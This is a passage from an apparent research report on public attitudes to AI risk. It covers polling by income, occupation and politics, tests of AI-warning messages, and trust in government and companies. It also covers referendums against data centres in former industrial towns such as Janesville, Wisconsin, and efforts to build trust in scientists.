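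It is less clear that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, although the warnings had grown much louder. But Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to self-driving cars, so it might not capture a rise in fear of extinction.

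Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its survey with Bentley University, reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. After a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain. These increases do not measure how much people discount expert warnings.

### Income and schooling

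The most useful comparison comes from YouGov's American polling in spring 2026, shown in the table below. "Harm" combines people who expected AI to have somewhat or very negative effects on society, and "benefit" combines those who expected positive effects. The last column gives the share who chose "scared" when choosing words for their feelings about AI.

| Group | Expect harm | Expect benefit | Scared |
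|---|---|---|---|
| Family income under $50,000 | 47% | 24% | 23% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 45% | 34% | 24% |
| $100,000 or more | 37% | 44% | 22% |
| No degree | 48% | 25% | 26% |
| Degree | 40% | 42% | 18% |

Poorer people were 20 percentage points less likely than the best-off to expect AI to do society good, but only 10 points more likely to expect harm. The other 10 points come from poorer people being more likely to expect neither or be unsure. The 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gap could be, because YouGov interviewed only 254 people in the top income group, and a comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 10 points.

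Fear of AI hardly varied with income. Among people on high incomes, 51% called themselves "concerned", compared with 45% of the poorest group. So poorer Americans seem to worry about AI roughly as much as richer ones but hope for much less from it.

This is what one would expect from people who discount reassurances but not warnings, like the furniture worker who heard in 2000 that trade with China would bring new opportunities. It isn't proof, though, because nobody in the survey heard a reassurance and then reported whether they believed it. People may also expect little from AI because it has done little for them.

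People can also feel both hope and fear about AI, so a lack of hope is not the same as belief in a warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have unintended valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both.

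A larger survey found a clearer link between low income and worry about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects, and so were women. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

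Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the income gap to grievance. Better-off people trust institutions more because the system works for them, and they see AI as part of that system. Poorer people already feel the system works against them and see AI as one more pressure on their lives. On this account, distrust makes people more worried about AI, so people in a town that has lost its industry would be more worried than most.

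Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that poorer people worry more about AI because they trust institutions less and feel more aggrieved. This is plausible, but the evidence for the worry comes from one survey and the evidence for the distrust and grievance comes from separate research. Testing the connection would require checking whether distrustful people worry more about AI than trusting people with the same income.

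### Occupation and fear for one's own job

In the December 2025 survey from the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2026), Americans in manual and service work, including industry, farming, shops and hospitality, were more likely to expect AI to have negative effects than those in technology, research, finance and other knowledge-based work. They were also more worried about job security.

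Nurses, civil servants and charity workers were also more negative, though factory closures had not affected most of their jobs. The two pessimistic groups may both get less out of AI. People in creative and knowledge-based industries were 16 or 17 points more likely than average to use it for work or study.

People in coal counties had a reason to doubt warnings about coal, because it paid their wages. The people with a similar reason to doubt warnings about AI are mostly programmers, consultants and marketing staff. Few of them live in a former mill town, so its residents should have less motive to dismiss the danger than those of a prosperous city. That could change if a data centre became the town's biggest employer.

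The South Carolina survey also asked about science and AI separately. About three-quarters of Americans said that science has a positive effect on society, a figure that barely changed over four surveys, while opinions of AI were more divided. Someone with a low opinion of AI may still trust scientists, and may agree with some of them about AI.

Many workers worry that AI will affect their own jobs, but few people say it already has. In YouGov's spring survey, 36% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job or have their hours or pay cut because of AI. Only 2% of all respondents said this had already happened to them, and 74% knew nobody it had happened to. Most people who expect AI to destroy jobs must therefore be relying on what they have heard, so their worry is a fair sign that they believe a forecast.

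Lower-paid workers also seem to worry about AI. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes a poll of workers earning under $50,000 by the polling company HarrisX and the job-training organization Merit America. It found that 52% were fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs, and 48% saw potential in it. Because the 52% includes both fearful and unclear workers, it gives little indication of how many were afraid.

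In Britain, one in three adults think AI could put their job at risk, rising to nearly half of those under 50, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. Many people who worked in pits and shipyards that closed have since retired, so they have no job to lose to AI.

Retired people can still worry about AI in general. Pew found that 59% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about it, the highest share of any age group, although they were the least likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. If a former industrial town has an older population than a city, that alone may make the town somewhat more wary of AI.

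### What the polls imply for a former mill town

No poll appears to have compared places that lost an industry with similar places that did not. Pew and Gallup published their 2026 results mainly by age, and Gallup also by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 Americans in June and July and published its results by party, age and use of AI. Of these pollsters, YouGov comes closest to a geographic breakdown, with results for four regions of the United States.

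In YouGov's spring survey, 50% of people in the Midwest expected AI to harm society, compared with 38% in the Northeast. This is weak evidence that industrial decline makes people more worried about AI. The Midwest figure comes from 227 people, and a 12-point gap between two groups this small could be chance. The Midwest contains much of the old steel and car belt, but it also includes Chicago and a great deal of farmland, and the Northeast has lost plenty of factories too.

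The national figures at least allow an estimate of a town's views from its mix of graduates and non-graduates. The comparison of trust in scientists used an imaginary mill town where 15% of adults have degrees and a city where 40% do. If graduates and non-graduates in both places answered as they did in YouGov's survey, 47% of adults in the town and 45% in the city would expect AI to harm society.

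Voting patterns would have the opposite effect. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris. If 70% of the town's voters chose Trump and 40% of the city's did, 63% of voters in the town would see such a risk, compared with 66% in the city.

Both gaps are tiny, and the calculation suggests that most people in both places, including the mill town, see AI as a serious danger. But it assumes that people in the town think like people elsewhere with the same schooling or party, and a study of dislocation would have to test that assumption. The closure itself could have made them more suspicious of AI companies or more tired of disaster warnings.

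Finding an effect this small would take a very large survey. If one adult in twenty lived in a badly hit place, Pew's 3,488 respondents would include about 174 of them, and the result for that group would have a margin of error of at least 7 points. To detect a difference of 3 points, a pollster would need more than 1,000 people from such places, which would take more than 20,000 interviews. Researchers could reach that number by pooling several years of polls, then match each respondent's postcode or county to a record of past job losses, as others have done for vaccination.

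Politics may soon matter more than it does in these figures. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has since risen to 61% among liberals but is 44% among conservatives. So liberals account for most of the increase.

The figures don't show why liberals' views changed. Party cues are one possible explanation, since Trump's administration has favoured fast development of AI. The pattern resembles an early stage of what happened to trust in scientists, where a small gap between the parties soon became a wide one. If concern about AI divided in the same way, it would probably become lower in former industrial counties that have moved towards the Republicans than elsewhere, and observers might then attribute the difference to factory closures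 rather than partisanship.

The pattern so far looks different in Britain, where NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey, suggests that income and digital skills may influence people's attitudes to AI regulation more than their politics do.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether warnings about AI make people care enough to act, which is a separate question from whether people believe them. The researchers want to mobilize the public to demand rules on AI, and they suspected that talk of extinction was a poor way to do it. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes (jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction), and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

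Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical person saw each message about three times, so the researchers could work out how strongly people preferred one to another.

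Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, with all three doing about equally well. Weapons had modest appeal, while people tended to pick inequality, mental health and extinction as least compelling. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

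Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health score was low mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist. Without that line, the theme would have averaged zero, the middle of the scale. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

The method also can't distinguish disbelief in a risk from giving it a lower priority. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction and someone who believes it could happen, but whose son has just lost his job, might both pick a message about jobs as most compelling and one about extinction as least. Extinction can therefore come last in this test even though two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate chance of it.

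YouGov's spring survey, which did not make people choose between concerns, found a similar pattern. In it, 45% of Americans were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 18% were very concerned about it ending the human race.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, pay more attention to information they can connect to their own lives, and judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

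If people take warnings more seriously when they have lived through something similar, warnings about AI job losses should be more persuasive in Libby, Montana, than in most of the country. People there remember what happened to the town when its main employers shut down. The risk of extinction would be as abstract to them as to anyone else.

Warnings about job losses may not lead people to demand limits on AI. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Former industrial areas may be different, because factory and mine closures there changed how people voted. But people in coal country mostly blamed environmental rules rather than cheap gas, so people can respond to job losses politically and still blame the wrong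 cause. A warning about jobs might lead people in these areas to demand limits on AI, or on something else.

Amodei's prediction concerns entry-level white-collar work, which is less common in a former mill town than in a city. Some people there might feel that it is now other people's turn to lose their jobs. Others would think of the children and grandchildren who went to college to avoid the mill. The test slightly supports the second reaction, since people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children.

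A warning about jobs can also prompt reassurance, usually that workers will retrain and new industries will hire them. Many people at the Appalachian county fairs doubted promises of this kind. A campaigner who opened with jobs in such a place might lose the audience by closing with a retraining scheme.

No one has reported the results of the message test by local job losses, so all of this remains inference, and campaigners may not find out soon whether it is right. Trippenbach and colleagues used the five-country survey to identify the two groups that would be easiest to mobilize. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" tend to be highly educated and work in mid-level white-collar jobs, and "World Guardians" are more affluent than average and follow the news closely. A campaign aimed at these groups would concentrate on people who mostly live outside the areas that lost jobs. People in a former mill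 town might miss its warnings because it didn't target them.

### Do people think company warnings are marketing?

Some critics treat AI companies' warnings that their products could end civilization as advertising, because the warnings also imply that the products are powerful. This suspicion is probably strongest among people who already distrust big business.

Landymore reports that when Politico asked Americans directly, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risks as a marketing stunt, and calls these sceptics a loud minority. The other 74% presumably include some people with no opinion, so they did not all find the leaders sincere. The sceptics also may not think AI is safe. They could all come from the third of the public who did not see at least a moderate risk, or they could all think that AI might destroy humanity and that its makers are exploiting that possibility.

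A hypothetical example shows how much this suspicion could weaken a warning's effect. Suppose a company head's warning raises a believing listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to 40%, while people who consider it a marketing stunt stay at 20%. If 26% of the public are in the second group, the average estimate rises to about 35%. If 40% of a distrustful town were in that group, the town's average would rise to 32%, slightly below the national average but well above the original 20%.

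Trust in the companies is much lower than belief in the danger. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% the year before. In the five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people also distrusted the executives promoting the technology.

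Three in five people in Britain do not like the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). Tobacco and gambling firms are still far more unpopular (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). People can dislike a tobacco company and be certain that cigarettes are dangerous, and people who dislike AI companies may likewise believe warnings about AI.

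Distrust of AI companies gives people a reason to doubt what a company head says, including a warning that AI might kill them. But it also gives them a reason to fear AI, because a company that doesn't care about the public is unlikely to keep a dangerous product under control. In the first lockdown, people in the European regions hit hardest by the financial crisis may have stayed at home for a similar reason, if they expected little protection from the state.

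Evidence from young Americans suggests that worry about AI can grow even as trust in the businesses using it falls. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. A third factor, such as a bad job market for graduates, could explain both changes, and neither question concerned extinction. But if losing trust in companies made people dismiss the dangers of AI, one would expect the share who saw more harm than good to have fallen.

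People who agree with a company head's warning in a poll may have already held the same view, so their agreement doesn't necessarily show that they believe the warning because of who gave it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs. In the same survey, six in ten thought that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, so many of those who agreed with Amodei probably held his view before they encountered it. The polling company Opinium did the interviews between 16 and 22 April, months before the September warnings.

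To find out whether the speaker matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the same warning from different messengers, which none of these polls did. One group could hear it from the head of an AI company, another from a university scientist and a third from an employee who had resigned, while a fourth heard nothing. Everyone would estimate the danger before and after. If people strongly suspect that the warnings are marketing, the company head should change their estimates least. The employee might change them most, having given up a salary to speak.

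The same experiment would measure discounting in dislocated communities if the researchers recruited enough people from former industrial towns and from similar towns that kept their employers. They could also test a reassurance, such as a company head's promise that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, to see whether people in the former industrial towns doubted it more than the warning.

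## Whether distrustful communities would accept rules on AI

Judging by national polls, most people in former industrial towns see AI as a serious danger. But someone who fears AI may still deny that the national government or AI companies have a legitimate right to make the rules.

### Who would make the rules

Under national licensing, a company would need a government's permission to build or release its most powerful AI systems, much as a drug company needs permission to sell a drug. The law would bind only the companies that build such systems, so residents of a former mill town would not have to do anything to comply, whereas a lockdown fails if millions of people ignore it. Distrustful voters could still elect politicians who promise to repeal the law, so their acceptance would matter mostly at elections.

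Governments can also test AI systems and publish the results. People who expect officials to hide problems will give little weight to a passing result, but they would pay more attention if a system failed. An agency that had passed every system so far could hardly reassure them at all, because they would expect it to pass a dangerous one too.

Companies can set limits for themselves, for example by promising not to release a system that fails certain tests. Such a promise binds only the company, but it still raises a question of legitimacy, because a company that chooses its own limits also chooses how much danger everyone else lives with, and the public never gave it that authority. The company can also usually drop the limits, and in the experiments on help for declining counties, people liked a plan least when one official could cancel it alone.

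Surveys have measured support for AI rules, but no survey of dislocated communities has tested whether people would accept AI rules they dislike. That acceptance would be better evidence of legitimacy than support is, because people who like a rule seldom question anyone's right to make it.

### Trust in government and trust in AI companies

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey asked about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and about banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for the bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

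Trust was lower, averaging 3.09 out of 7 for the governments involved in AI and 3.42 for the companies. The typical respondent therefore wanted limits on AI but trusted governments even less than the companies those governments would be limiting. Still, people who said governments had the power to regulate AI outnumbered those who said they didn't by about 28 percentage points. People who said chatbot makers didn't put safety over profits outnumbered those who said they did by about 27 points.

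Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each kind of trust was related to support for limits, comparing people with similar incomes, education, politics and other characteristics. In the table, a coefficient of +0.23 means that support was 0.23 standard deviations higher among people whose trust was one standard deviation higher, if they were alike in everything else in the equation. The equations in the two right-hand columns also include perceived risk, which combines answers about extinction and about harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations.

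| | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, with risk added | Bans, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be zero) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

People who trusted government more tended to support limits on AI more, and people who trusted companies more tended to support them less. Perceived risk was more strongly related to support than either kind of trust. Once the analysis accounted for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted opinions on bans. People who trust the companies may oppose bans mainly because they see less danger.

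The figure for trust in government is positive only among people who trust AI companies and AI systems equally. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28) or banned (−0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems.

The measure averages three questions, and only one asks whether people trust governments. The other two ask whether governments are able to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the coefficients for the two policies fell from 0.23 and 0.20 to 0.09. Much of what looks like trust may therefore be a belief that regulation would work. Bullock and colleagues warn against using the combined measure to judge trust in government more broadly.

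These figures allow a rough estimate for a town whose people are one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust. Low trust in government would reduce their support for slowing AI by 0.23 standard deviations, but low trust in companies and in AI would raise it by 0.27 and 0.37. The net result would be 0.41 standard deviations more support, or about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Support for bans would rise by 0.30 standard deviations, or about half a point.

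If the town distrusted only governments, its average support for slowing AI would fall from 4.79 to about 4.4, which is still above the midpoint. A one-standard-deviation loss of trust is also very large. The 2008 crisis opened a gap about a third that size between the most and least exposed European regions. On this evidence, distrust of government alone would slightly reduce support for AI rules, while distrust of everyone involved would increase it somewhat.

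The estimate assumes that trust shapes opinions about rules, but those opinions could also shape reported trust, since someone who already wants AI stopped has a reason to say they distrust the companies. Respondents answered all the questions in one survey, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The survey also did not record whether respondents' areas had lost an industry, and it is more than three years old. Education had no detectable link with support for limits, which is weak evidence against the assumption that less educated places would resist them.

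### A data centre on the site of a car plant

People answering surveys consider hypothetical rules, but some former industrial towns have had to make a real decision connected with AI. Developers want to build data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI systems, and old factory sites have the land and power supply they need.

Janesville, Wisconsin, is the best-documented case. General Motors (GM) ran an assembly plant there from 1919 to 2008, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American politics. The plant once employed 7,000 people. Solman and Buhre reported for PBS, in *Janesville, once a symbol of the Great Recession*, that unemployment in the town rose to 13% when the plant stopped work. George Cullen, head of the Chamber of Commerce, told them that the town had since gained as many jobs as it had lost, but the site was still an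 empty, contaminated lot of about 250 acres.

The city had tried to fill the site. The City of Janesville's *Initial Data Center Insights* (2025) lists more than ten possible projects in five years, in industries from solar energy to distribution, each with 130 to 1,700 jobs. None got beyond a first review, mainly because of the time and cost of cleaning the soil.

In 2025 Viridian Partners, a Colorado developer, offered to clean up the site, at a cost PBS put at about $30 million, and to build a data centre campus worth over $8 billion. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Janesville Moves Forward With Data Center Plans* (2025) reports that Viridian expected 1,200 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, about one permanent job for every twelve GM had once provided. (The PBS transcript gives at least 13,000 construction jobs, which may be a mistake.) The campus would need up to 800 megawatts of power.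 Viridian had not disclosed which company would use the campus.

At a public hearing in October 2025, roughly two dozen residents spoke against a data centre and two people, both from the business group Forward Janesville, spoke in favour of continuing the process, according to Kaukauna Community News' *Proposed Wisconsin data center could be a billion dollar project* (2025). Several opponents called for a referendum. In November more than 20 residents spoke against Viridian's proposal, but the Janesville city council voted 5–2 for a non-binding letter of intent. The city manager, Kevin Lahner, said in the City of Janesville's *Interview with Katie Myers Highlights* that if the city couldn't get the best possible deal, "we'll walk away".

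The opponents used both a petition and an election to overrule the council. In January 2026 the city clerk certified 3,927 signatures on a petition to put the future of the site to a vote. That spring, voters elected two opponents to the council, which promptly ended the agreement with Viridian. The Chamber of Commerce also withdrew its support.

The petition went to the ballot in November, although the project was already dead. It requires the city to get voters' approval before agreeing to any development worth more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of the site. It passed with 62.82% of the vote (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Business groups had campaigned against it, and one warned afterwards that the uncertainty would send investment elsewhere. They have a point, since more than ten smaller projects had already failed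 there without a referendum requirement. Viridian told PBS that it hoped to revive the plan.

### Secrecy, power bills and AI itself

The residents' complaints covered a good deal of ground, and AI was a small part of it.

| Subject | What people in Janesville objected to |
|---|---|
| Power | Higher energy prices and the amount of electricity that data centres use |
| Surroundings | Water use, noise, light, and a site in the middle of a residential area |
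| Health | No input from a public health expert before the council's vote |
| Secrecy | Private talks with the developer, and a slow response to residents' concerns |
| Neglect | City investment that doesn't help low-income residents |
| AI itself | Nothing from the residents quoted in news reports |

Some of the local worries were based on evidence from elsewhere. Solman and Buhre mention that the country's largest grid operator expects data centres to add more than $6 billion to consumers' costs over three years, but its grid does not cover Janesville.

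The complaint about secrecy turned out to have the best evidence behind it. On 12 May 2026, a residents' group called SNOW Janesville received the city's emails with developers, seven months after requesting them and after threatening legal action. Wisconsin Newspaper Association's *City of Janesville defends data center discussions about GM plant site* (2026) summarizes the local paper's findings from the emails. Viridian and the city had been in contact since mid-2024, a year before the city owned the site, and in May 2025 Viridian sent the city what it called a proposal. Yet in a July 2025 memo, the city wrote that data centre companies had come forward "when the news of our acquisition became public", without mentioning the earlier contacts.

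The city replied that these were preliminary inquiries and that answering a developer's questions is not negotiating. Its rules allow staff to discuss private projects in confidence. Still, residents who had suspected the city of keeping things from them could now point to documents. Their suspicion began well before the documents came out, since the petition and the council election both came first.

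Cassandra Pope, who spoke at both hearings, told the council that she didn't trust "these big, billion dollar corporations" or trust the city government to hold them to account. Going by the 2023 survey, her distrust of companies should make her want regulation and her distrust of government should make her doubt it. The referendum offered people like her an option the survey did not, a binding rule that voters would enforce themselves. The town's distrust of officials led to an extra rule that restricted the officials as well as the developer.

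That could matter for AI, but a national agency can't hold a vote on every AI system, and a vote would be a poor way to judge a technical test. Janesville's objections were partly about who knew what and when, and an agency could address those by publishing applications and test results before it decides. It's unclear whether that would satisfy people in a town like Janesville.

Jael Holzman, who covers the disputes for the climate news site Heatmap, told PBS that worries about AI, including its effect on future employment, have made people "especially riled up" about data centres. She was describing the whole country, but the same may be true of Janesville. Opponents have good reason to talk about noise and water at a hearing, because a council can refuse a building on those grounds but can do nothing about superintelligence. So the record of a planning dispute is a poor guide to how much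 its participants fear AI.

But Garrik Harwick, of the local electricians' union, told PBS he would love to see the site used if a project could employ a lot of people and add to the tax base. If the campus had opened, several hundred families would have depended on it for income, which would have given them the same kind of reason to doubt warnings about AI that miners had to doubt warnings about coal.

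### A paper mill, and forty other votes

In Wisconsin Rapids, the developer PNK Group proposed a very large data centre on the site of an old paper mill. Opponents formed a group, South Wood County Neighbors for Responsible Development, in April 2026 and campaigned for six months. On 20 October the city council refused the permit by 7 votes to 0 (Conley, 2026, *Wisconsin Rapids common council says 'no' to data center permit*; Kmosena and Betti, 2026, *Wisconsin Rapids rejects permit for data center*).

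The objections on record are about the quality of the proposal. Marissa Johnson, of the residents' group, called the application incomplete and "terrible". The mayor, Matt Zacher, said he did not oppose all data centres, but that if the city allowed a really bad one, "we are living with it for the next 20, 50, 70 years". Neither mentioned the dangers of AI. The council reached the decision residents wanted, so they could distrust the developer without distrusting the city. Unlike in Janesville, they did not need to replace councillors or change the rules.

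The other votes of 2026 are evidence against the idea, suggested by these two towns, that losing an industry makes people hostile to data centres.

- In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the technology company Oracle is building a $15 billion campus, about two-thirds of voters gave residents more power over development incentives.
- In the village of Wrightstown, also in Wisconsin, 87% told the village that they did not support data centres.
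- In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% rejected data centres in an advisory vote. In Granite City, a steel town near St Louis, and three neighbouring townships, at least 74% did, according to Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

Schulz counts 41 ballot measures across the country responding to data centres in the November elections alone. Voters favoured limits in all of the year's measures except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Janesville's 63% was lower than any of the other results above, but its measure was binding and would also cover a large factory, so the figures are not comparable. A Gallup poll cited by PBS found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so a former car town that votes against one is doing what most places would do.

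These results also don't show much about AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed them to anger over utility costs and pollution. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Schulz that economic anxiety and anger at being shut out had contributed, but her organization campaigns for more openness about data centres, so she might be expected to say so. Miller quotes a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the question combined the two.

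Holyoke, Massachusetts, an old paper-making city, came a little closer to judging AI itself. In June 2026 it banned AI data centres citywide after a proposal to build a 20-megawatt one beside the Connecticut River (Gelinas, 2026, *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*). The ban names AI, but its supporters may have used the term only to describe the building they wanted to stop.

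### Scientists who share people's background

If distrustful people would accept rules more readily from someone they trusted, it matters how that trust is earned. Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, found that the same groups of Americans have trusted scientists less than others do for half a century, by about the same margin throughout. These groups are poorer people, less educated people, women, Black people, religious people and people in rural areas.

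If factory closures had turned poorer Americans against scientists on a large scale, the gap in trust between them and better-off people should have widened after 2000, but it did not. National averages could hide changes in a few hard-hit towns, but they make a general effect unlikely.

Druckman and colleagues also found that people in the less trusting groups trust a scientist more if the scientist shares their characteristics. Women, for example, trusted female scientists more than male ones. People saw scientists like themselves as better intentioned and, in most cases, as more honest. The more trusting groups mostly did not care who the scientist was, so choosing a different speaker would do little to reduce their trust.

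This suggests that a computer scientist who grew up in a mill town might persuade more people in Janesville to take AI warnings seriously than a better-known one from Stanford. The inference is tentative because the study measured trust in scientists, and people who trust a speaker may still not believe a particular claim about AI or accept a law. AI warnings also come from company heads, and a shared birthplace may not help much if people suspect the speaker of selling something. Desmond's argument about status supports the inference, because if people doubt whose interests an expert serves, a shared background gives them at least some reason to think the expert has theirs in mind.

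### Five short messages that failed

Gligorić and colleagues (2025), at the University of Amsterdam, tried to raise conservatives' trust in scientists. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre in Minnesota, describes the study in *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. The researchers asked 7,800 American adults about their confidence in 35 scientific fields. Liberals had more confidence than conservatives in every field, although the gap was smaller for technical fields such as industrial chemistry. Conservatives doubted climate scientists, medical researchers and social scientists most.

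They then tested five short interventions on the conservatives. Some showed how scientific results agreed with conservative beliefs, and others presented conservative scientists. None of the five raised trust. Bastiaan Rutjens, the senior author, thinks stronger interventions would have to show people what science can do for their own lives.

This result may be compatible with Druckman and colleagues' finding that people trust scientists like themselves. Their study compared trust in different scientists, while this one tried to change people's trust in scientists generally by showing them a few. A conservative could well trust the conservative scientist he is shown without trusting other scientists any more. Politics may also affect trust differently from sex, race or a rural upbringing.

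If so, anyone who wants to warn distrustful people about AI should look for a speaker they already trust rather than expect a short message to repair their view of science first. The study doesn't show that the warning itself would fail, and it tested conservatives across the country, whose distrust may have little to do with lost industry. At the Appalachian county fairs, one sentence about the end of coal changed what some people wanted, though nobody had tried to raise their trust beforehand.

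### Football, finger pricks and community partners

A slower approach is to work through organizations that people already know. Between December 2020 and April 2023, the University of Oklahoma's health centre and a state public health institute helped local groups run 465 Covid testing and vaccine events in 29 of Oklahoma's 77 counties. The partners included churches, fire departments, employers and Black fraternities, and the events served rural, tribal and urban communities with poor access to health care.

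Bray, Jervis and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy COVID-19 interventions*, held focus groups and interviews with 27 people who had organized or staffed these events. Participants said their communities had little trust in national bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but more in the state's big universities. Medical credentials and being nearby helped the universities earn trust. One organizer reluctantly admitted that people paid attention to the university "simply because of the football".

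The organizers thought information worked best when it came from the university and passed through a local group. They relied on conversation and usually told people that the choice was their own. "It doesn't matter to me what personal choice you make," one nurse would say, as long as it was an educated one. The organizers admitted what they didn't know, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers had wanted their scientists to do. Some were reluctant to be vaccinated themselves but still helped because they saw the events as neutral.

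Antibody tests were unexpectedly popular. People who were sure they had had Covid and were immune could take a finger-prick test and learn that it found no antibodies. Organizers said this made people reconsider in a way that general advice did not. The tests could also backfire when people took a result as proof that they didn't need the vaccine.

Trust was easy to damage. When the university sent too few staff, queues grew and people lost patience. The research also required a questionnaire, meant to help researchers understand these communities. It took about 15 minutes and included a question on gender identity. In conservative rural areas some people refused to finish it or walked out, and one man dropped the tablet on the table and called the questionnaire "too woke".

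The approach was also expensive. Local groups received $888,000 in incentive payments and the events carried out 8,054 tests, or about $110 a test before other costs. The groups had to spend the money on reducing illness and deaths from Covid, but that covered projects such as walking trails and after-school programmes, so communities got visible benefits.

Bray and colleagues did not measure whether trust or vaccination rose. They relied on what organizers remembered, and organizers have reasons to think well of their own events. The organizers were also describing people who chose to come.

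Some of this might carry over to AI. A state university could explain a warning about AI, or the reasons for a licensing law, through a union branch or a church that people in the town already know. The antibody test is harder to copy because it gave people information about their own bodies, and no personal test can show how likely AI is to escape human control. A warning about jobs could come closer if a local employer were willing to say which tasks it expected AI to take over. People also came to the events for a free service they wanted, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a meeting about AI rules.

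The organizers left the choice to the listener, which would be the hardest part of their approach to keep for rules on AI. A vaccine is a personal decision, so a nurse can honestly tell people that it is up to them, but a licensing law binds everyone, including people the conversation didn't persuade. People in Janesville seem to have wanted the same respect, which they got by voting.
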